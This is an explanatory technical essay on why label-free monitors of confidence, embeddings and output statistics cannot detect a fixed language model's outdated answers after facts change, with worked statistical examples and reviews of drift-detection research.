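# Why monitors of confidence and output statistics miss a language model's outdated answers

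## Stale answers and the monitors meant to catch failing models

A large language model learns its facts from training data that contains little or nothing written after a certain date, called the training cutoff. When facts change after that date, some of the model's answers go from right to wrong even though the model hasn't changed. Companies that run language models watch them with automatic monitors, but many of these monitors have no correct answers to compare the model's answers against. They track how confident the model is, what people ask it, or how often it gives each kind of output. Whether such monitors can detect outdated answers matters to anyone who relies on a model for facts that change.

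Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV had succeeded him by the end of May. Between 28 and 30 May, journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT "Who is the Pope?", and journalists at the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Gemini and Copilot the same question. All three assistants named Francis, and Copilot also gave the date of his death. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports these answers. For the study, the union, the BBC and other public broadcasters had journalists grade four assistants on news questions. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left those posts. The assistants declined to answer 17 of the 3,113 questions.

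Those assistants could draw on web pages as well as their training, and the EBU traced some errors to out-of-date sources and others to a misreading of current ones. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) report a case with higher stakes in *LLMLagBench*, a benchmark that estimates a model's cutoff by asking about dated news events. They asked Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct, a Meta model whose cutoff they put at about October 2023, an indirect question about whether blood lead levels of 15 µg/dL in manufacturing workers call for intervention. The answer relied on the older, higher thresholds of OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator. It did not mention the EU's 15 µg/dL limit, adopted in early 2024, and expressed no doubt about whether its figures were current.

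The law is changing more gradually than that account suggests. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/869* (2024) sets the binding limit at 30 µg per 100 ml of blood (the same unit as µg/dL) until the end of 2028 and at 15 from 1 January 2029, though any reading above 9 already calls for medical surveillance. The limit fell from 70 to 30 on 10 April 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Limits down for on-the-job lead exposure* (2026). The directive does not change the rules in the United States, where a 2022 OSHA notice gives 60 µg/dL in general industry and 50 in construction as the levels at which an employer must take a worker off exposure. The model's answer was therefore poor guidance for a European factory, but it is an imperfect example of an outdated answer, because the model left out a rule it could not have learned rather than repeating one that had lapsed. Giving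 70 as the EU limit today would be a clearer example.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

A *stale answer* is one that was once correct and that a later event has made wrong. A *fabricated answer* is a wrong answer that was never correct at any date. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, separate the two with a dated list of office-holders. In their example A coached a team until 2020, B coached it from 2020 to 2023, and C has coached it since. Let the model's cutoff fall in 2022 and let the questions arrive in 2026. With two questions of a different sort added, the same timeline yields four kinds of failure:

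| Question in 2026 | Model's answer | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who coaches the team? | B | Stale: right at the cutoff, wrong since 2023 |
| Who coaches the team? | D, who never coached it | Fabricated |
| Who coached the team in 2018? | B | Wrong period: a real coach, but A held the job that year |
| In which month did C take over? | "I don't know", or a guess | Never learned: the event came after the cutoff |

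No later event can change the answer to the question about 2018, so a wrong answer is a mistake about the past rather than a stale answer. The question about C's first month had no answer before 2023, so the model has no older answer to repeat. It can decline or guess, and a wrong guess is a fabrication.

LLMLagBench consists of questions of this last sort, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, and models often decline to answer them. Grok-4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% on events before its cutoff to 77% on later ones. The rate for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, rose only from 5.9% to 32.2%. A model has much less reason to decline "Who is the Pope?", because its training data contains an answer that was correct at an earlier date.

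Naming A as the coach in 2026 is also a stale answer, because A was once correct, but A left before the cutoff, so the model had some chance to learn of the change. Elbadry and colleagues distinguish the two cases with labels that can mislead, reserving "stale recall" for A and calling B "obsolete-current". Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a cutoff of September 2022, gave both kinds of answer. It named Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, several years after he had left, and Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when Josh Shapiro had replaced him. Here "stale" covers both, though Wolf is the purer case because that answer was right when training ended.

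The distinction between stale and fabricated answers is also only as reliable as the historical record. Elbadry and colleagues classify an answer as fabricated when it matches nobody on the Wikidata timeline for that post. They acknowledge that a gap in the timeline or an unusual spelling of a name can make a real former coach look invented.

### Labels and two kinds of shift

All of this sorting depends on knowing the right answer. In machine learning, a correct answer used to score a model's answer is called a *label*. Benchmarks come with labels, but live traffic mostly doesn't, partly because labels are expensive to produce. To get 1,713 usable questions, Pęzik and colleagues started with about 80,000 news items, had a language model extract about 8,400 candidate questions, and then checked the candidates by hand. In the EBU study, journalists in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to its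 core questions. An assistant with millions of users receives more queries than that in minutes, many of them worded in ways nobody has used before.

Labels can also come late. A lender learns whether a loan was a good one only when the borrower repays or defaults. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 sources, observes that correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, and that engineers use changes in its inputs and predictions as stand-ins. Free text is even harder to monitor because, as *LogitScope* (2026) points out, open-ended outputs and subjective judgements of quality make it unclear what a monitor of a language model should measure. Labels for *mutable facts*, meaning facts that can change, also go out of date when the facts do. In June 2025, an answer key from March would still have marked "Francis" as the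 correct name of the current pope, although he had died in April.

Let X be a query and Y its correct answer, which may differ from the model's answer. P(X) is the share of traffic each query makes up. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, is how likely each possible answer is to be the correct one for a given query. Both can change over time. For "Who is the Pope?" in March 2025, P(Y|X) was 1 for Francis and 0 for everyone else. By June it was 1 for Leo XIV.

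*Input shift* is a change in P(X), the distribution of queries. If 2 in every 1,000 queries concern the papacy in an ordinary week and 40 do in the week a pope dies, the inputs have shifted, even for questions whose answers have not changed. *Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X), which means that the same question has a new correct answer. Either can happen without the other. Engineers usually call them data drift (or covariate drift) and concept drift.

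Monitors track input drift far more often than concept drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and sorted what they monitor into fifteen properties. Input drift was among the most common, while concept drift came last, with two sources.

### What label-free monitors compute

A *label-free monitor* uses the queries, the outputs and sometimes the model's internal state, but no labels. With most of these monitors, the operator records some quantity while the system seems to be working well, keeps recording it afterwards, and sets an alarm for when recent values differ too much from the earlier ones. Families of monitors differ in which quantity they track.

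Confidence monitors track the average probability that a model assigns to its own answers over a day or the last few hundred queries. Some instead track entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible outputs. A fall in average confidence or a rise in entropy triggers an alarm. The rationale given in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) is that a model becomes less certain when it meets unfamiliar patterns, before any labels arrive to confirm that it is making more mistakes. One variant estimates accuracy from confidence. If a model's stated probabilities have matched its success rate in the past and its average confidence this week is 0.91, its estimated accuracy for the week is about 91%.

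Embedding monitors detect unfamiliar material directly. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar content have embeddings that lie close together. *Embedding drift* is a change in where the queries, or the answers, tend to lie. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version for language models that choose among fixed options, such as which department should get a support ticket. The system computes an embedding for each input and measures the distance to its nearest neighbours in a pool of familiar inputs. An input counts as unfamiliar if it is farther from its neighbours than 95% of the familiar inputs are from theirs. About 50 in 1,000 inputs cross that line on ordinary traffic, so if 200 cross it, people are asking about something new.

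Other monitors need only a log of the model's outputs, not the correct answers. They track the average length of answers, the share of refusals, or how often each answer occurs. A jump in refusals like Grok-4's would show up at once. Saeed and colleagues use a chi-squared test to compare answer frequencies in the last 50 predictions with those in a reference period. Suppose a model normally answers "yes" and "no" equally often, but its last 50 predictions contain 35 of one and 15 of the other. The statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count: (35−25)²/25 + (15−25)²/25 = 8. With two possible answers, the statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance only about one time in twenty, so 8 is grounds for an alarm.

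*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) generalizes this idea. For a given condition, such as one kind of prompt, it defines the reading at time t as D(p_t, p_0), where p_0 is the distribution of responses in the reference period, p_t is the distribution at time t, and D is a measure of the distance between them. One such measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the yes-or-no example, it is ½(|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5|) = 0.2.

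A monitor of roughly this type already runs at scale. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checks whether commercial models change behind their APIs, the interfaces that customers' programs use to reach them. It records the log probabilities that a model assigns to the first token (a word or word fragment) of its reply, then compares batches from two different times with a permutation test. The test repeatedly shuffles the batches together and measures how often a random split differs as much as the real one. The method can detect a single step of further training. Across hundreds of endpoints, it found dozens of shifts that no provider had explained.

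*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) adds disagreement between models to the label-free signals a monitor can use. It does not list concept shift alone among them, for reasons that need a separate explanation.

### Scoring the monitors

Researchers who test a monitor have labels showing which answers are stale, and they usually report its performance as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose three answers are stale and three are still correct. A monitor gives the stale ones suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the correct ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of a stale answer and a correct one, the stale answer has the higher score in seven. The answer scored 0.9 ranks above all three correct answers, and those scored 0.6 and 0.4 each rank above two. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or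 about 0.78. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC measures only the ranking, so somebody still has to choose the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. With the threshold at 0.5, this monitor flags two of the three stale answers and one of the three correct ones. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct answers it flags, is one in three. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then catches only one stale answer.

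When a monitor watches a whole stream of traffic, a false alarm is one raised when nothing in the stream has changed. Saeed and colleagues set their alarm levels by simulation so that at most 5% of unchanged streams raise an alarm. A company with 200 unchanged streams would then get up to ten false alarms on average. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) accepts up to 15% in its test on question answering. Its method isn't label-free, since it combines a small number of human labels with many more that another model generates. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of a language model as change-point detection, the statistical problem of spotting when a stream of data starts to behave differently. In that setting, a monitor that raises fewer false alarms also takes longer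 to detect a real change.

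## Why the readings stay the same when only the correct answer changes

Label-free monitors cannot detect a concept shift that comes without an input shift. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The model is fixed, and so is everything it receives besides the query, such as instructions and documents.
2. The monitor's reading depends only on the queries, the outputs and the model's internal state.
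3. The distribution of queries is the same after the change as before it.

The readings therefore also have the same distribution before and after the correct answer changes. Any test based on them is exactly as likely to raise an alarm after the change as it was to raise a false alarm before it.

The proof takes a few lines. Let Q be a day's queries in the order they arrive, M the model together with its instructions and documents, and U the random numbers it uses to sample its outputs. The outputs and internal states are all computed from Q, M and U, so the monitor's reading is R = g(Q, M, U) for some function g. The correct answers appear nowhere in that formula. M stays the same, U comes from the same random process every day, and Q has the same distribution as before, so R does too. A test raises an alarm when R falls in some set C of suspicious values. Therefore

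P(R falls in C, after the change) = P(R falls in C, before the change).

The left side is the test's *power*, its chance of detecting the change. The right side is its false-alarm rate.

A before-and-after comparison would also pick up ordinary differences between Sunday's traffic and Monday's, so the strict comparison is between the Monday on which an office changes hands and the same Monday had the office not changed hands. The proof is the same, and it holds however elaborate g is, whether g is an average, an embedding distance, or a neural network trained on every activation in the model.

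### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 10,000 queries a day, and 200 (2%) of them are about who holds a certain office. The model gets 9,000 right, including all 200 of these, so its accuracy is 90%. Overnight, somebody new takes office. The next day, the model gives the same 200 answers, but now they are all wrong. It gets 8,800 right, so its accuracy falls to 88%.

The operator tracks daily average confidence, which is normally 0.90. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the day's 10,000 queries are independent, the daily average has a standard deviation of 0.2/√10,000 = 0.002. The operator sets the alarm at 0.8967, which is 1.645 standard deviations below the usual average, so that it goes off on 5% of ordinary days. After the handover, the daily average has the same mean and standard deviation as before, so the alarm still goes off on 5% of days, which means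 the test has 5% power. An operator who estimates accuracy from confidence would still report 90%.

More traffic doesn't make the handover easier to detect. With a million queries a day, the daily average varies by only 0.0002, so the operator can raise the threshold to 0.8997, but the alarm still goes off on 5% of days with or without the handover. A more sensitive threshold doesn't help either, because one that raised the alarm on 50% of days after the handover would also raise it on 50% of ordinary days. The reading distinguishes days after the handover from days before it no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5.

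With labels, the same change is easy to detect. Daily accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so a drop of 0.02 is more than six standard deviations, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would almost never miss it. Even a random sample of 500 labelled answers would reveal it on about four days in ten. The monitor misses the change because it has no labels, and no amount of unlabelled data would help.

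False alarms could also lead an operator to trust a useless monitor. If the alarm has an independent 5% chance of going off each day, the chance of at least one alarm in the 30 days after the handover is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The chance is the same in any 30 days without a change, but an operator who looks only at the month after a change could conclude that the monitor usually detects changes within a month. An evaluation therefore has to count the alarms in uneventful months too.

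The argument applies to detecting that an answer has changed, not to ranking queries by how likely their answers are to be out of date. On the ranking task, Elbadry and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93 for probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A probe can give "Who is the Pope?" a high score because popes get replaced, but if the model is fixed, the score is the same the day before a pope dies and the day after a new one takes office.

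### The result in research on data streams

Researchers who study data streams, such as card payments and sensor readings, knew of this limit long before anyone used language models as reference works. They usually trace it to Žliobaitė's workshop paper *Change with Delayed Labeling* (2010), which examines when a change can be detected before the labels arrive. According to *Fast Unsupervised Online Drift Detection Using Incremental Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (dos Reis, Flach and colleagues, 2016), Žliobaitė showed that some kinds of drift are undetectable without labels and proposed a method for detecting the rest.

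Her method slides two adjacent windows of equal size along the stream and tests whether their contents come from the same distribution. The windows can hold either the inputs or the classifier's outputs. Of the three tests she tried, she favoured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. If each window held one day's 10,000 confidence scores from the example above, a gap of more than about 0.019 would raise an alarm at the 5% level, but the handover does not widen the gap.

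A tutorial by Krempl and Spiliopoulou (2013), *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams*, states that unlabelled data can reveal a change in P(Y|X) if a change in P(X) is related to it. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* that if P(X) does not change, detection without labels is impossible, because unlabelled data show only P(X). They disagree with a 2012 classification by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, which had put this kind of shift among the easier ones to deal with.

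This limit is now a standard assumption in applied work. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a paper from American Express, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) start from the identity P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X). They write that without labels, a change can be detected only if it affects P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes.

Most of this research concerns classifiers with a fixed list of input features. A monitor can measure far more in a language model, including the probability of every token, the variety among repeated answers and thousands of internal activations. But a fixed model computes all of these from the query, so they add no new information about the world beyond what is in the query.

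Souza and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for information that helps determine the correct label but is missing from the inputs. For "Who is the Pope?", the hidden context includes the date. Adding today's date to every prompt would not solve the problem. The model's input would then change daily, so strictly speaking the first premise would be false, but the date advances in the same way whether or not a pope has died, so readings based on it would be the same in both cases. The argument therefore needs only a weaker first premise, that what the model receives besides the query may vary as long as it varies in the same way whether or not the fact changes.

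Souza and colleagues also describe a partial exception. Clusters of data points can drift gradually until the overall distribution looks much as it did at the start, with the labels in different places. Comparing the first window with the last shows almost no difference, but a monitor that follows the windows in between can detect the movement because P(X) changed along the way. When an office changes hands, there is no such movement to detect unless people also change what they ask.

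This limit affects how companies spend money on labels. Dos Reis and colleagues designed their system to save labels by requesting them only after a label-free alarm, and they report only a slight loss of accuracy. That works when a change moves the inputs. After a handover like the one in the example, the system would request labels only as often as it raises false alarms, so hardly any of the labelling budget would go towards finding the stale answers.

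### Reversing the outcomes of loans

Oleg Solozobov ran the comparison on real records in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. The data cover 1,370,742 loans from the American platform Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple logistic regression classifier to predict defaults from the 2008 loans and left it unchanged for the next ten years. Four monitors produced a reading for each year. Two used the population stability index, which measures how far a histogram has moved from its original shape. One of these tracked the borrowers' features and the other tracked the model's scores. The remaining two monitors tracked the entropy of the predictions and the distribution of the model's confidence.

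Solozobov then reversed the recorded outcomes of some loans, so that defaults became repayments and vice versa. The share of reversed loans rose from 3% in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onwards, while the borrowers' details stayed the same. None of the four readings changed in any year. In 2013, for example, the index for borrowers' features was 1.890 with or without the reversals. Adding random noise to three features, including income, raised it to 1.944, and also reversing 20% of the outcomes left it at 1.944.

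The design guarantees these zeros. The monitors never use the outcomes, and the same loans went through the same classifier both times, so the monitors received identical inputs. Solozobov acknowledges this and calls the result a "structural verification". It is a useful check that a programming error hasn't leaked the outcomes into the monitors, but it is not independent evidence for the argument. A companion study of 590,540 online transactions also found zeros, for the same reason. In live traffic, each day's queries are a fresh sample, so the readings would vary by chance from day to day and only their distribution would stay the same.

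The experiment is more informative about ordinary drift. Lending Club's borrowers changed so much after 2008 that all four monitors were in alarm every year from 2012, before Solozobov altered anything, so their alarms could not signal a further change.

The paper also suggests that concept shift can show up as disagreement between models, although the loan experiment could not test this because it had only one model. If both models are fixed, they compute their answers from the same queries, so the distribution of their disagreement rate stays the same when only the correct answer changes. Suppose one model has a cutoff in 2024 and the other in June 2025. They disagree about the pope from the day the operator installs the newer model, which may be months after Leo XIV took office, and the disagreement is informative only because somebody trained that model on later text.

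### Shifts that a different score would detect

A monitor can also miss a change because it reduces each example to a single number and discards the part that changed. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) proves a theorem about this for a family of tests that process a stream one example at a time.

Each of these tests scores every example with a fixed function A. It then ranks each new score among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random, and rescales the rank to a number between 0 and 1, called a p-value. As long as the examples keep coming from the same distribution, the p-values spread evenly over that range. The test bets against this evenness with a starting stake of 1, and its capital, called a conformal test martingale, grows when the p-values bunch together. If the distribution never changes, the chance that the capital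 ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, so an operator can use 20 as an alarm level.

According to the theorem, if the examples are independent and a shift leaves the distribution of A's scores unchanged, the p-values remain independent and evenly spread. This is because independent scores from one distribution are equally likely to arrive in any order, so a new score is equally likely to take any rank. No betting strategy can then expect to make money, and no test of this kind that uses A can detect the shift, however large it is.

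Hallberg Szabadváry demonstrates this with a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits with 92.6% accuracy. The score A was the classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability it assigned to any digit. Hallberg Szabadváry replaced each digit in a test stream with a handwritten letter, picked at random from the five letters on which the classifier's confidence was closest to its confidence on that digit. The new stream consisted only of letters, but its confidence scores closely matched those of the original. The test's capital behaved just as it did on digits, whereas it grew exponentially on letters chosen without regard to confidence.

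This case resembles the stale-answer problem in that confidence stays level while the model's answers go wrong, but a different score would detect the letters. For example, an embedding monitor could compare the shapes of the images, which differ between letters and digits.

The difference can be stated exactly using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero only when they are identical. Let P be the distribution of examples before a shift and T the distribution after it. Then

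D(P‖T) = D(P_S‖T_S) + E[D(P_α‖T_α)].

P_S and T_S are the distributions of scores, P_α and T_α are the distributions of examples with score α, and E is an average over scores under P. The test can detect only the first term on the right. For the matched letters, that term is close to zero, and nearly all of the difference between digits and letters is in the second term. A different choice of A would move some of that difference into the first term.

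Let P and T be the distributions of everything a label-free monitor can access (queries, outputs and internal states). If the correct answer changes while the model and the queries do not, P and T are identical and the left side is zero. Both terms on the right are then zero for every A, so even a better score would have no difference to detect.

Hallberg Szabadváry shows that the hidden term disappears when the score A is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an example is after the shift than before it. In practice nobody knows the distribution after the shift, so engineers can only approximate this score. But for a concept shift with unchanged queries, the ratio is exactly 1 for every combination of query and output, so even the ideal score is constant.

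*Conformal Blindness* (2026), an earlier paper by the same author, contains an example that is easy to mistake for the stale-answer case. It uses two correlated quantities, X and Y, and a score equal to the probability density of Y given X. When their averages move from (0, 0) to (20, 10), the new points are completely separate from the old ones, yet the p-values stay evenly spread. When the averages move only to (2, 2), the test's capital rises above 10²⁵⁵. The test misses the larger move because Y is still, on average, half of X, a relationship that the smaller move breaks.

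Solozobov cites the paper as a formal account of changes in P(Y|X) that leave P(X) alone, but in the paper's example P(X) changes, P(Y|X) does not, and the forecaster's predictions remain as good as before. The test also uses the labels, Y, which is why it detects the broken relationship so easily. Adding a second score, based on each point's distance from the centre of the original cloud, lets the test detect the large move as well.

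### When the model or its sources change

Operators can make the fixed-model premise false more easily than the other two. With retrieval, a system searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Once a page about the new pope is in the collection, the answer to an unchanged question can switch from Francis to Leo XIV. A web search can have the same effect within hours of the news.

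Label-free monitors can detect a switch like that. In the worked example, a log of answers would show the old office-holder's name falling from 200 mentions a day to none. But this alarm goes off when the system starts giving the right answer, which may be long after the old one became wrong. If the search keeps returning old pages, as it did for some of the errors that the European Broadcasting Union's journalists found, the system keeps giving the old answer and the readings don't change. A more useful warning could come before the switch is complete, if some searches return old pages and others return new ones. The model may then alternate between the two names, which would raise the entropy over its answers.

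Updating the model has similar effects. The new version may correct the stale answer or repeat it, but either way it probably words thousands of unrelated answers differently. An alarm on the day of the update is most likely caused by the update.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* presents a method for detecting such updates. Chauvin and colleagues applied it to 189 endpoints (each the address of one model) from ten providers, sending each one the letter "x" once an hour for more than four months. Even an unchanged model returns slightly different log probabilities each time, partly because the server processes each request alongside those of other customers. The researchers therefore flagged a change only when the difference between two adjacent windows of 24 readings was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

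The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked about some of the changes, two providers said they could not share details and two others did not reply. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about one every 14 months, so it is realistic to assume that a model stays fixed for long periods, at least for models without search. However, the strict threshold may have missed smaller changes.

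Many things can set off this kind of alarm, including further training, new hardware, a different system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), or a switch to lower-precision weights that are cheaper to run. The method does not distinguish between them, and Chauvin and colleagues argue that customers should know about all of them. The death of a pope does not set off the alarm, because the query is always "x" and a fixed model's predictions after "x" don't depend on who is pope. An endpoint monitor detects changes to the model, so it misses answers that become outdated because the world has changed. If the monitor raises no alarm, that is some reason to think the model would still give the same answers as last month, including any that have since become wrong.

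*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) extends this monitoring to endpoints that don't reveal probabilities, using only the text of the replies. Its method searches for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model shifts how often each one appears. In tests, it came close to the accuracy of methods with more access, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method. It also has nothing to detect when the model stays the same and only the correct answer changes.

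### Which premise a remedy has to break

Since the conclusion follows from the three premises, anything that reveals a changed fact has to make at least one of them false.

| Remedy | Premise it breaks | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain the model on newer text | The system is fixed (1) | Text that reports the change |
| Add retrieval or web search | The system is fixed (1) | Current pages among the results |
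| Label a sample of recent answers | The reading uses only queries, outputs and internals (2) | Labels that are themselves up to date |
| Check answers against news, a database or a model trained later | The reading uses only queries, outputs and internals (2) | A source that already includes the change |
| Watch for changes in what people ask | The queries are unchanged (3) | A change in the fact that also alters people's questions |
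| Use a better measure of confidence, entropy or embedding distance | None | Cannot detect the change |

User feedback can also make the second premise false. If people who know the new office-holder's name click a "wrong answer" button, the number of clicks depends on the correct answer, which the queries and outputs alone do not reveal. But the clicks are only as reliable as the users' knowledge, and someone who has to ask who holds an office often can't correct the reply.

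An operator who knows that a post changes hands about every four years can treat an answer about who holds it as riskier the longer ago the model's training ended. This also goes beyond the second premise, because elapsed time is not a query, an output or an internal state. But the estimated risk rises at the same rate whether or not anyone has left the post. The estimate can help the operator decide which answers to check first, but it cannot show which are outdated.

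## When the questions change along with the answers

The blind-spot argument depends on people asking the same things before and after a fact changes. Events that change facts often change what people ask too. When a pope dies, for example, more people ask who the pope is. Whether a label-free monitor detects this shift depends on how strongly people react and how much of the traffic their questions make up.

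### How much people's questions change

Chatbot operators rarely publish their logs, so most of the evidence comes from web searches and Wikipedia. Yoshida, Arase and colleagues (2015), in *Wikipedia Page View Reflects Web Search Trend*, found that Wikipedia page views correlate closely with how often people search the web for popular keywords.

*Wikipedia and Westminster* (2020) reports that views of British MPs' Wikipedia pages peaked around the 2016 referendum, the 2017 election and the reshuffle that followed Theresa May's arrival as prime minister. The reshuffle changed the answers to many questions about who held which post. But views started rising on the day the 2017 election was announced, weeks before any seat could change hands, so an alarm that day would have come before the answers changed.

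Changes in medical advice get a weaker and less regular response. In *Drug Safety in the Digital Age*, Hwang, Bourgeois and Seeger (2014) studied online activity after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued drug warnings in 2011 and 2012. Google searches for a drug rose by an average of 82% in the week after a warning, and views of its Wikipedia page rose by 175% on the day of the warning, according to *Researchers say FDA should take more active role*, a news report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

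Those averages include cases in which hardly anyone reacted. Sinha, Freifeld and colleagues studied the response to two FDA notices about the sleeping pill zolpidem (Ambien) in *Social Media Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Drug Safety Communication* (2018). On 10 January 2013, the agency recommended lower starting doses, particularly for women. American searches for "ambien" peaked that week and returned to normal within days. On 14 May, the agency announced that it had approved new labels with revised doses. Searches rose slightly for a day or two but stayed below their 1 May level. A statistical test found a break in the search series in January but not in May.

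Sinha and colleagues suggest some reasons for the difference. The January notice came with a press release and more social media posts, and readers may have taken the May notice for a clarification. If these reasons are right, the number of queries depends more on publicity than on whether an answer has changed.

Professionals can also react late. Callahan, Pernek and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Information Seeking and Drug-Safety Alert Response by Health Care Professionals*, analysed 212 million searches on UpToDate, a medical reference that many American hospitals subscribe to. In August 2011 the FDA warned that high doses of the antidepressant citalopram could disturb the heart's rhythm. News coverage spiked at once, but searches on UpToDate peaked more than ten days later and stayed high for much longer. Part of that delay may come from the researchers' seven-day averages. Even so,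 a monitor of clinicians' questions could have raised no alert in the first week, when the old advice was already out of date.

### How an input monitor registers a surge

A monitor based on embeddings compares two clouds of points, one for a reference period and one for today. It works in three steps:

1. Compute an embedding for each query in both periods.
2. Measure the distance between the two clouds, for example the distance between their averages.
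3. Raise an alarm if, in a permutation test, that distance exceeds 95% of the distances between random splits of the same queries.

Suppose one topic's share of the traffic rises from p to p′, while the mix of questions within that topic and within everything else stays the same. If m is the average embedding of the topic's queries and r the average of all the others, the overall average moves by

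(p′ − p)(m − r).

A topic that grows from 1% to 2% of traffic therefore moves the average by only a hundredth of the distance between that topic and the rest, or 0.008 if that distance is 0.8. With 10,000 queries a day, each typically 0.9 from the centre of the cloud, the averages of two ordinary days differ by about 0.013 by chance. The surge raises this typical gap to about 0.015, and whether that triggers an alarm depends on how much the gap varies between random splits. Maximum mean discrepancy is a more sensitive distance that compares many features of the clouds at once, but the surge also shifts it by only a hundredth of its value between the topic and the rest.

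A monitor that looks for unfamiliar queries, like the nearest-neighbour system that Saeed and colleagues built, might not flag "Who is the Pope?" after a pope dies. People asked the same question before his death, so it already has close neighbours among the familiar queries.

The *population stability index* (PSI) works on categories instead. The operator sorts queries into topics, or into ranges of some number such as length, and compares each category's share today, a, with its share in the reference period, e:

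PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e).

Every term is zero or positive, because a − e and ln(a/e) have the same sign. Many companies treat a PSI above 0.2 as drift, a rule of thumb that Solozobov mentions in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*.

### How the rest of the traffic dilutes a surge

If a service receives 10,000 queries a day, of which 1% normally concern the papacy, and that share doubles to 2% after a pope dies, the daily count of papal queries rises from 100 to 200. The standard error of the count from chance alone is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so anyone watching the count would notice a rise of ten standard errors.

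The PSI over two categories, papacy and everything else, is

(0.02 − 0.01) ln(0.02/0.01) + (0.98 − 0.99) ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0069 + 0.0001 = 0.007.

That is about a thirtieth of 0.2, the customary alarm level. The PSI is still 0.007 if "everything else" is split into fifty topics that all shrink in proportion. Papal queries would have to grow from 1% to about 9.5% of all traffic for the PSI to reach 0.2.

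Few events change the mix of questions that much. *Sudden Attention Shifts on Wikipedia During the COVID-19 Crisis* (2020) reports that articles about the pandemic passed 2% of page views only in some languages and on some days. Even if a topic rose from 0.01% to 2% of queries, its population stability index (PSI) would be about 0.11.

An operator can address this by counting each topic separately and setting the alarm by its standard error. This works for the papacy, and it would still work with a thousand topics. Requiring a change of about four standard errors would keep the chance of any false alarm on a given day near 5%, and a change of ten would easily exceed that threshold. Changes in small topics are harder to detect. If one query in 10,000 concerns a particular drug, the 175% rise that followed the average FDA warning would take the daily count from one to about three, which often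 happens by chance.

Sensitive tests also detect changes that don't matter. Real traffic varies more than independent random draws would, because it changes with the day of the week, school holidays and the news. Solozobov cites work by Eck and colleagues on deployed supply-chain models, in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test they ran was highly significant but none was operationally meaningful.

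A surge in queries can also raise estimated accuracy while actual accuracy falls. Suppose a model is 99% confident about who the pope is, and on all other questions its average confidence and accuracy are both 90%. If papal queries double from 1% to 2% of the total, average confidence rises from 90.09% to 90.18%, and any accuracy estimate based on it rises too. But if the pope has changed and the model still gives the old name, actual accuracy falls from 90.1% to 88.2%.

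### Surges without changes and changes without surges

Queries may surge or not, and the answer may change or not, which gives four combinations.

| | The answer changed | The answer stayed the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries surged | Who holds a British ministry, after the 2016 reshuffle | Questions about Kashmir's history on Kashmir Solidarity Day |
| Queries did not surge | The dose on zolpidem's label, May 2013 | The capital of France on an ordinary day |

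An input monitor can separate the top row from the bottom one. Finding stale answers means separating the left column from the right.

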